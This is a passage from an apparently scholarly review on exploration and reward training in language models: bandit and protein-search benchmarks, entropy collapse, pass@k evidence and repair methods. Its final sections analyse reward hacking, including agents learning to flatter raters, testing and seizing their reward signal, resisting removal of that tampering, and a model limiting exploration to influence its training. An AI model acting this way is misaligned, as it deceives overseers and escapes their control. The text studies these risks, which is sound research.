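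Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested more recent models on a simulated search for a good protein among 160,000 candidates. A model gets 60 noisy measurements, in rounds of four, and can use each on a new candidate or on one it has already tested. Most candidates don't work, and the simulator rejects orders to measure them. At the end, the model nominates one candidate and is scored only on that candidate's true value. The best possible value is 8.76. Karim and Keon ran the search on an artificial set of values, where a search starts from a candidate with a value of 6.87, and on data from two real proteins, including GB1.

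| Player | Re-tests, artificial data | Value of final choice, artificial data | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Simple fixed rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

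The simple rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries random small changes to it. Karim and Keon chose the number of re-tests after seeing which worked best, which gave the rule an advantage. Its lead over the models on the artificial data was small. On GB1, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule, though the difference is uncertain, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 did far worse.

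The models seem to have re-tested heavily because they could not generate more new candidates. Greedy reward-seeking is a less likely explanation, since a re-test in this task itself earns no reward. Giving the models a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced re-testing, and on GB1 it raised the value of the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. A summary of earlier measurements, which had been important for GPT-4, changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points.

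Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. In 78 per cent of searches on the artificial data, it had measured its final choice only once, although it sometimes reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens before a round. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still used most of their measurements for re-tests even with reasoning switched on. These newer models therefore make different mistakes, and not all of them are too greedy.

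### From short games to long tasks

In a bandit game, the experimenter knows which arm is best and can simplify the problem until difficulty no longer explains a failure. A model that always picks the worst of three arms with noiseless rewards has a real weakness. Similar failures appear in less artificial settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times in a row between two other agents to do a task. They usually committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that first explore and then exploit beat language models on every interactive task, whatever the number of attempts.

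However, an agent on a long task rarely faces the same choice 50 times and receives a numerical reward after each attempt. When a coding agent's fix fails, the error message may explain why, so one attempt can teach it far more than a reward of 0 or 1 would. The names of files and functions usually describe what they do, so relying on them saves time. A model that explores poorly among buttons with random rewards may therefore still do well at programming. A good bandit player may do badly on long tasks, because bandit problems don't require it to take several steps to get useful information, or to avoid experiments it can't undo.

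Most of these tests also gave the model no tools, whereas an agent that can run code could use UCB to choose its actions. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that tools and summaries substantially improved choices on problems of medium difficulty, though every model still did worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting the data. The models were more useful for suggesting which actions to try when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions. This suggests using the model to propose options and an algorithm to choose among them.

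That works only if someone recognises that the task calls for exploration. In Austin and colleagues' experiments, OLMo hardly explored unless the prompt stated that the task was a bandit game.

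## Experiments with reward training of language models

Reward training changes a language model's weights, which stay fixed when the model plays a bandit game. The learner in reward training is a policy gradient method, and proofs about such methods imply that it can fail to learn a good response in two ways. With some updates, the model can settle permanently on a worse response. With others, by the coverage-collapse theorem, the best response can become so rare that training would take impractically long to make it common again. Experimenters can't track the probability of every possible response, so they use indirect measures to look for these failures.

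Most of the experiments use an automatic checker that marks answers 0 or 1. The usual training method is GRPO. For each prompt it draws a group of responses, often eight, and gives response $i$ the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight responses get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

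### Falling entropy

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its choices. For a single token it is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a),$$

and experimenters average it over many positions in the model's responses. A model that hesitates equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one of them 99 per cent, entropy is 0.06, and if it is certain, entropy is 0.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three policy gradient methods and no penalty for leaving the starting model. Entropy dropped almost at once and then slid towards zero, while accuracy rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gain. The relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy fitted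 the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

which implies a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy runs out. The two percentages agree with the curve if entropy starts at about 0.3. At such low values $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so the curve is nearly a straight line, and each unit of lost entropy goes with about the same gain in accuracy.

Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain performance by losing entropy and stop improving when no entropy is left. The curve alone does not establish this, because a model that learns the right answers also becomes more certain, so its entropy would fall even if training worked perfectly. In the running example, a learner that always chooses the better arm has an entropy of zero.

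Their analysis of the mechanism is more informative. If an update changes the score of each token $a$ by a small amount $\Delta z(a)$, entropy changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z(a)\big).$$

Training lowers entropy when it reinforces tokens that were already likely, and raises it when it reinforces unlikely ones. Successful responses consist mostly of tokens the model already favoured, and the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model whose responses are less varied finds fewer new successes and so reinforces an even narrower set. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the fall in entropy, and models whose entropy falls further are also worse calibrated,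 so their confidence is a poorer guide to their accuracy.

In these explanations, the narrowing is a side effect of the update rule, not a result of the model deliberately limiting its exploration.

### Success in one of many tries

Researchers test whether training has removed useful alternatives by giving a model several tries at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability $p$, the chance of solving it in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$.

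Suppose that training changes a model's success on two problems as follows:

| | Success per try, problem 1 | Success per try, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

On any single problem, pass@1 and pass@256 rise or fall together. Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls only if correct responses to some problems have become rarer, so this pattern suggests that the model has lost alternative responses.

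A drop in the chance of solving a problem within 256 tries does not prove lock-in. If the success rate per try falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, that chance falls from 92 to 23 per cent, but the model still produces a correct response about once in a thousand tries, and further training could make such responses more likely.

### Do trained models solve new problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with the models they started from, giving each model up to 1,024 tries per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images. The trained models did better on the first try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the starting models caught up and usually overtook them.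 On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
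| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, single-try success on new problems more than doubled and pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, single-try success rose by another 3 points and pass@256 fell by 4. The large gain therefore came early, with little loss of alternative solutions. A comparison of six training methods also suggests that this loss is small early in training. Three of the methods (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on the new problems, and GRPO's figures in that comparison are from step 150.

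On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 at least once, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably but adds no fundamentally new ones. They also found that the starting model assigns high probability to the trained model's responses, although they checked this on only two AIME problems. In *distillation*, a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one. By contrast with reward training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of tries. Distillation gives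 the learner examples of responses it would rarely have produced itself.

Low entropy explains only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. The training had changed which responses were likely as well as how varied they were. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites earlier work in which raising the temperature during training only delayed the fall in entropy.

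The number of responses per prompt probably matters too. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent of groups of eight responses will contain a correct one. In the other groups all the grades are 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the weights used to solve it. With 32 responses, the figure rises to 28 per cent. Yue and colleagues found that groups of 32 gave a somewhat higher pass@128, though each training step takes more computation and they ran this version for only 220 steps.

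### Objections to the pass@k evidence

At large $k$, a model can pass by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64 per cent of the problems right in 1,024 tries at each. A starting model could therefore overtake its trained version by guessing more widely, without reasoning better.

To test this objection, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. This left 18 of 30 problems, and the starting model still overtook the trained one. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a grade-school set, 24 of the starting model's 25 solved problems had at least one valid line of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the starting model, leaving out an ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained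 model. These samples are small, but lucky guesses can't easily explain the programming results, because a response has to pass a whole set of tests.

Another objection concerns what counts as an ability. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so strictly speaking the starting model already contains every solution that training could produce. The claim that training adds nothing new is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of tries. If training raised a solution's probability from one in a million to one half, a user would reasonably call this a new ability, and it would count as one under pass@256. Yue and colleagues found almost no such cases, which is a stronger result than showing that the solutions were already possible. Pass@256 is also a poor guide to usefulness if nobody can tell which of the 256 responses is correct.

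The best-known reply is that longer training, or training in a different form, does expand what a model can solve. The developers of ProRL, which resets the reference policy during long training runs, claimed this for prolonged training in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a curriculum of problems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could eventually overtake the starting model. But in their own runs, pass@256 got worse as training went on, so duration alone is unlikely to explain why the ProRL results differ from theirs. Resets, a different mix of problems or a different starting model would have to explain it. Training one model on the same problems, with and without resets, would show whether the resets are responsible.

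### Graders that make mistakes

Rad and colleagues, whose bandit model of imperfect checkers appeared earlier, group a model's responses to a prompt into *modes*, such as recurring ways of solving a problem, and treat each mode as an arm. Let $p$ be the total probability of the incorrect modes, and let $J$ again be the grader's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones. Under GRPO with small steps,

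$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,(S_{\text{correct}} + S_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the grades. $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the sum of the squared shares of the modes among correct responses, and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for wrong ones. Every factor except $J$ is positive, which is why the sign of $J$ decides the outcome and the other factors affect only the speed. Learning is fastest when the model is right about half of the time, and it stops altogether if the model never produces a correct response.

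The model also predicts that training with a perfect grader makes correct modes less diverse. A correct mode gains on the other correct modes if its share exceeds $S_{\text{correct}}$. With two correct modes at 60 and 40 per cent, $S_{\text{correct}}$ is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the larger mode grows and the smaller one shrinks, even though both always earn a reward of 1. The correct mode that was most common at the start eventually takes almost the entire share. The shares of wrong modes instead become more equal.

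This is one explanation for falling entropy, but it can't by itself explain falling pass@k. In the model, the share of correct responses to every prompt rises as long as $J$ is positive and the share starts above zero. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured must come from what the equation leaves out, such as small groups of responses and weights that all prompts share.

In the Python experiment mentioned earlier, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with a grader that made random errors. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of these on the first try.

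| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results fit the prediction about the sign of $J$ but are less informative about the claim that noise only slows learning. The models with noisy graders were still behind when training ended, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether these models would catch up.

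In the two settings with $J = 0.3$, missing correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their late-stage learning rates, but those rates imply the opposite order, because errors should eventually fall like $1/t^2$ if the grader never rejects a correct answer and only like $1/t$ if it sometimes does. The early stage offers a better explanation. At an accuracy of 13 per cent, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 when the grader accepts few answers and 0.44 when it accepts most of them. The equation divides by $\sigma$, so learning should start about 2.3 times faster in the first case.

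Accuracy collapsed much faster at $J = -0.1$ than the equation predicts. It should at first have fallen about 15 times more slowly than it rose with a perfect grader, but over the whole run the fall was larger than the rise. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer responses, which the training software cuts off and grades as 0. This would make the effective $J$ more negative than intended.

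A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes these outcomes less extreme but doesn't reverse them. In the equation, the penalty gives training a stable end point between all correct and all wrong. When $J$ is negative, it prevents total collapse, but the model still ends up worse than it started.

The experiment also drew each grading error independently, so it did not test the case described earlier, in which a grader accepts the same wrong answer every time. For example, a test suite that never checks negative numbers always accepts code that fails only on them.

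### What the repairs respond to

Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve a model's alternatives. The proposals differ in what triggers them, and this determines whether they can protect a second correct approach to a problem that the model already solves:

| Repair | What it responds to | Does it protect a second correct approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | How spread out the model's choices are | Yes, but it protects wrong choices too |
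| Reward for rare or novel answers | How seldom a response has appeared | Yes, if only correct answers qualify |
| Pass@k objective | Whether a group contains at least one success | Not directly |
| Anchoring | Which alternatives the starting model found likely | Yes, if the starting model found it likely |

**Entropy.** A simple entropy bonus rewards a model as much for spreading its choices over nonsense as over sensible alternatives, which matters when there are tens of thousands of possible tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore uses a mask to apply the bonus selectively, and reports better results than earlier entropy-based methods. Cui and colleagues instead limit updates to the tokens with the highest covariance, because these updates lower entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises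 changes to them. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation page for their code, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did at its plateau. It raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. These gains are better evidence than the fitted curve that low entropy holds training back, because the researchers intervened to change entropy.

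The gains have not fully carried over to other settings. Li and Li (2026) tested the same methods against GRPO in *LAD*. KL-Cov raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.3 to 38.5 per cent, but on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 32.5 to 29.5 per cent and pass@16 from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent.

**Rare or novel answers.** A count-based bonus gives more reward to responses that have seldom appeared. Suppose two correct modes have shares of 80 and 20 per cent, and each receives a reward of 1 plus a small bonus proportional to one minus its share. The rarer mode then has the higher reward, and its score rises until the shares are equal. This reverses the winner-take-all competition in Rad and colleagues' model. However, if wrong answers also qualify, the bonus rewards the model for producing new mistakes. Takashiro and colleagues note that such bonuses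 can be effective but need careful tuning against the task reward. Neither they nor Li and Li include one in their comparisons, so it is unclear how well it works in practice relative to the other repairs.

**Pass@k objectives.** Instead of raising the chance that one response is correct, a trainer can raise the chance that at least one of $K$ is. On a single problem with grades of 0 or 1, the new gradient is

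$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^K\big] = K(1-p)^{K-1}\,\nabla p,$$

where $p$ is now the chance of a correct response. The direction is the same as in ordinary training, and only the weight changes. For $K = 8$, a problem with a success rate of 5 per cent gets a weight of 5.6, and one with a success rate of 50 per cent gets 0.06. The objective thus moves effort from problems the model can already solve to those it rarely solves, but it gives no credit for a second way of solving the same problem.

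Takashiro and colleagues tested their version, MaxPO, on five mathematics benchmarks. MaxPO raised average pass@256 over PKPO, an earlier pass@k method, by 5.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the gain comes from a less noisy gradient estimate. Takashiro and colleagues also report that MaxPO outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method.

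After an error, ordinary training makes the wrong token less likely, but the freed probability goes mostly to tokens that are already dominant, so neglected alternatives recover very little. To counter this, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, propose a method (APO) that also pulls probability back towards the starting model's eight most likely tokens, excluding the one that was just wrong. They chose eight because, in written solutions to 1,000 problems, the starting model ranked the correct next token first 84 per cent of the time and in its top eight 97 per cent of the time.

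The table shows averages over five benchmarks, as pass@1 followed by pass@k, with $k$ at 256 for the smaller benchmarks and 16 for the larger ones:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
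| APO | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

GRPO removed few alternative solutions from the two Qwen models but many from Llama, whose pass@k fell by 11 points. APO recovered only about 3 of those points. Its gains on the Qwen models are also fragile. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more than three quarters of APO's 1.5-point advantage over GRPO in pass@k comes from solving one extra problem on AIME 2024 and one on AMC 2023. The gain in pass@1 depends on precise settings, since changing the strength of the push against errors by 5 per cent in either direction cut APO's pass@1 from 50.7 to about 49.2 per cent, close to GRPO's 48.7.

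The ordinary penalty had inconsistent effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it always lowered pass@1, but it raised pass@k for two models and lowered it for the third. Yue and colleagues found that a weak penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

### Comparisons at equal compute

A repair that needs more samples may do no better than ordinary training given the same resources. Yue and colleagues used the same number of prompts and responses per batch for all six of their training methods except DAPO. DAPO had the highest pass@1 in training, but it needed three to six times as many samples per batch because it keeps drawing new ones, so the comparison was not at equal compute.

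Li and Li's method, LAD, stops strengthening a response once its probability has grown by a factor that depends on its advantage, so a response that starts out much more probable than the others can't keep gaining probability. In a bandit with 50 arms and three groups of good ones, LAD kept probability on all three groups, while GRPO put nearly all of its probability on a single arm. Li and Li had added a penalty to GRPO's objective that gave it the same ideal policy as LAD, so GRPO concentrated on one arm because of how it learned, not because of its objective. On the six mathematics benchmarks, LAD averaged 40.1 per cent, compared with 37.3 for GRPO and 38.5 for KL-Cov, the best of the entropy methods. On LiveCodeBench its lead over GRPO was smaller, at 33.5 against 32.5 per cent on a single try and 52.0 against 51.3 per cent on pass@16. Li and Li state that LAD takes the same resources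 to train as GRPO.

Wang and colleagues trained their methods on the same set of problems. This is a weaker control because methods can use different amounts of computation on the same data. None of these comparisons covers all four kinds of repair. A fair test would give each the same starting model and the same total number of sampled responses, and would let ordinary GRPO use any savings for larger groups.

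## Arguments about steering AI systems by reward

A fix that keeps a language model trying alternative responses helps it find whichever response its grader ranks highest. Researchers dispute two claims that designers rely on when they steer a system this way: that they can choose a reward that ranks the action they want first, and that training on this reward will produce a system that takes that action.

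### What "reward is enough" claims

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff rivals about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones and use conversation to predict messes. On this view, designers don't need separate objectives for perception, memory and language, because in a rich environment these abilities help maximise almost any reward.

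This claim is about which abilities an agent acquires, and it leaves open how the agent uses them. Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward may matter little for intelligence. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, open quarries and build a corporation. If they are right, a badly chosen reward can produce a very capable agent with an aim nobody wanted.

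Steering AI systems by reward relies on an idea that *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) mentions as background, that rewards can express a wide variety of goals. A single number can combine several objectives with weights, and human feedback can stand in for goals that are hard to define. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is a direct response to that paper. Weighted sums do have limits. Suppose one treatment scores 1 for effectiveness and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. Designers may prefer the third, but no weights that add up to 1 rank it first, because its weighted score is always 0.4 and one of the other two always gets at least 0.5. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would rank it first, so a single number can still work here if the designers know which formula they need.

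In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) favour *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. They argue that if an expert instead grades a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. With grounded rewards, a language tutor could learn from exam results, and a cooking assistant from whether people liked the cake. A neural network would combine such signals to suit each user's goal, and users' reports of satisfaction would correct it when it did this badly.

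Grounded rewards remove one cause of wrong rankings, but not all. For example, a tutor rewarded for exam results can raise them by drilling old papers. Silver and Sutton expect the corrections to deal with such cases, just as people revise the goals they set for each other after someone games the system. They accept that this can't guarantee perfect alignment. The corrections also have to arrive before the agent does something irreversible. If they depend on user satisfaction, they will miss an agent that pleases users without helping them.

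### One reward, several outcomes

Even if the reward is perfectly chosen, a designer who wants to predict what a learner will end up doing also has to know its learning rule. In the running example, all three agents have the same reward signal and the same unlucky start, but the greedy agent never tries the better arm again, whereas UCB1 and Thompson sampling soon do.

This objection does not refute the hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, because Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms not yet discovered. An agent that locks in does not meet this definition. The objection does apply to their further conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will become generally intelligent in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they acknowledge that learning will fail in some artificial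 environments.

Silver and Sutton treat poor exploration as a problem that better algorithms can solve. They mention optimism and curiosity as ways to keep agents out of "suboptimal routines", and think that language model developers have neglected such methods because human data made exploration less necessary. The bandit proofs support this view in settings where each mistake loses only one round's reward.

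### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training on reward does not generally produce an agent that aims at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A later note limits the argument to policy gradient methods such as PPO.

Turner's argument starts from the policy gradient update, $\eta\, r_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$, in which the reward only scales the step that makes the chosen action more or less likely. The policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it internally. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and throw it away. If the robot later works out what the button does, none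 of those tendencies gives it a reason to press the button.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually select agents that want reward. Turner answers that if the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, training selects as strongly for reaching the goal as for getting reward. If the goal is also the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that human brains are weak evidence here because they seem to do much more than learn from reward.

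Exploration enters the argument when Turner considers convergence theorems. With the comments beneath the post, his case has roughly these premises:

1. Training strengthens tendencies that have led to reward, and an agent gets no reward for actions it never takes.
2. Early in training, the agent earns reward by doing the task, so it develops goals related to the task.
3. A real agent won't try every action, because some would destroy it. It may therefore never try to seize control of the reward signal.
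4. A capable agent can foresee that seizing the signal would change its goals, and can avoid doing so for that reason.

If all four hold, the agent can keep its task-related goals even though another policy would earn more reward.

### Christiano's and Byrnes's replies

In a comment on the post, Christiano questioned whether limited exploration could do this much. He expects training to favour, over time, a policy of choosing whatever is likely to bring reward over a policy of trying to complete the task, because the first will tend to earn more reward. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. If a rater sometimes gives high marks to a bad answer that looks good, the agent encounters the mismatch between reward and task completion without trying anything unusual.

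Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thought incomplete exploration was very important. After the first few examples, an agent might want to complete tasks, to get reward, or both. If it mainly wants to complete tasks and understands its situation, it can avoid situations where completing tasks and getting reward require different actions, just as a person who knows a drug is highly addictive can decide never to try it. Byrnes did not present this as a safety argument, because an agent could protect its goals before they matched what its designers wanted.

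Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that Byrnes's account is plausible if reward matches the task almost perfectly except in some extreme case, such as the agent seizing control of the reward signal. Finnveden considered it less plausible if there are always small differences between the reward and the task, because the agent can then almost always get slightly more reward by thinking about what the rater will reward. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as regularisation, could still favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

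The fourth premise led to a separate dispute. Turner described an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth 1, and then faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries afterwards, it can stay out of the maze. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that could predict such changes could also predict the reward, and would pursue it. The outcome depends on whether the agent ranks predicted futures by their reward or by the goals it has already learned. Turner said he wasn't sure when, in quantitative terms, an agent would avoid the blueberry. By 2026, researchers were also considering whether a capable model might limit its own exploration to influence its training.

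### Testing the premises against the convergence results

Turner writes that convergence theorems don't apply "even a little" to agents in the real world. His example is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brought enough reward, value iteration would eventually send the agent there. He points out that real agents don't explore so exhaustively.

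But policy gradient methods, which are the subject of his post, don't need exhaustive exploration to be imposed on them. Softmax policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 because it keeps every arm likely enough to be tried again. In a bandit, the third premise therefore can't protect task-related behaviour forever. It can protect it for a long time, though. With two actions, a step size of $\eta$ and a gap of $\Delta$ in mean reward, the probability $q$ of the action with more reward changes on average by about

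$$\eta\,\Delta\,[q(1-q)]^2$$

per round. Suppose that completing the task honestly pays 0.7 on average, flattering the rater pays 0.8 and seizing the signal pays 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, a calculation that ignores randomness and compares honest work with one alternative at a time gives these results:

| Alternative to honest work | Starting probability | Rounds until the learner chooses it half the time |
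|---|---|---|
| Flattering the rater | 1 in 10 | About 1,300 |
| Seizing the signal | 1 in a million | About 33 million |
| Seizing the signal | 1 in a billion | About 33 billion |

The learner soon comes to favour flattery, even though it offers a smaller gain than seizing the reward signal, because it already flatters often enough to learn that flattery is rewarded. This supports Christiano on everyday differences between reward and task, and Turner on rare actions, if training is short. It also shows how the protection that comes from rarely trying an action could disappear as training improves. UCB1, for example, tries every action once at the start, so it would try seizing the signal.

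A similar issue came up when Wei Dai described how an agent might become a reward optimiser. If the agent observes its reward and wonders whether to increase it, a small change that made it answer "yes" would raise its expected reward, so training should push in that direction. Quintin Pope replied that training doesn't push the agent that way if it never tries answering "yes". In the two-action example, the average push towards the unlikely action is positive whenever $q$ is above zero, as Wei Dai's story requires, but it comes entirely from the rare rounds in which the agent takes that action. In all other rewarded rounds, that action becomes slightly less likely.

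The calculation does not test the fourth premise. A bandit learner can't foresee its own updates, and these theorems assume it cannot avoid them. The theorems also describe a learner's actions but not its motives. A learner that flatters its rater may want a high reward, want approval, or have picked up a habit, and the difference would matter only where these lead to different actions.

### Agents that test the signal

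Turner expects limited exploration to keep an agent away from its reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from observations. Like Turner, they start from the fact that ordinary experience does not separate the task from the reward that comes with it, but they conclude that such an agent has an incentive to control the reward.

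In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses a thought experiment that removes the problem of choosing a good reward signal. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Cohen explains that designers can't just tell the agent to make the world better, because nobody knows how to write a program that selects actions to achieve that. The agent has to infer its goal from the rewards.

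Two hypotheses fit all of the agent's experience. The *task hypothesis* is that the reward is the number on the box, and the *signal hypothesis* is that it is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both make the same predictions, so more data doesn't change how much the agent believes either. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Since the signal hypothesis correctly describes the equipment, the agent will receive a 1.

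Whether the agent runs this test depends on how it values information. Suppose that it currently earns 0.6 per round, and that holding up the card would cost it 0.1 in lost work for one round if the task hypothesis is right. If the signal hypothesis is right, it can gain 0.4 in every round from then on. Let $x$ be its belief in the signal hypothesis and $\gamma$ its discount factor. The test is worthwhile if

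$$x \cdot \frac{0.4}{1-\gamma} \;>\; (1-x)\cdot 0.1.$$

An agent that cares only about the current round tests the signal if $x$ is above 20 per cent. An agent that gives more weight to the future needs less suspicion to run the test. The threshold falls to 2.4 per cent with a discount factor of 0.9, and to 0.25 per cent with 0.99.

After a successful test, the agent also has a reason to stop people from taking the card away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving them none for activities like growing food.

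The full argument, from testing the signal to this conclusion, relies on the following assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for its rewards.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on the result.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the task hypothesis.
- Testing is cheap under both hypotheses.
- Among the many actions open to the agent, some would give it control of the signal.
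- The agent can win against people who try to stop it.

### Replies to the tampering argument

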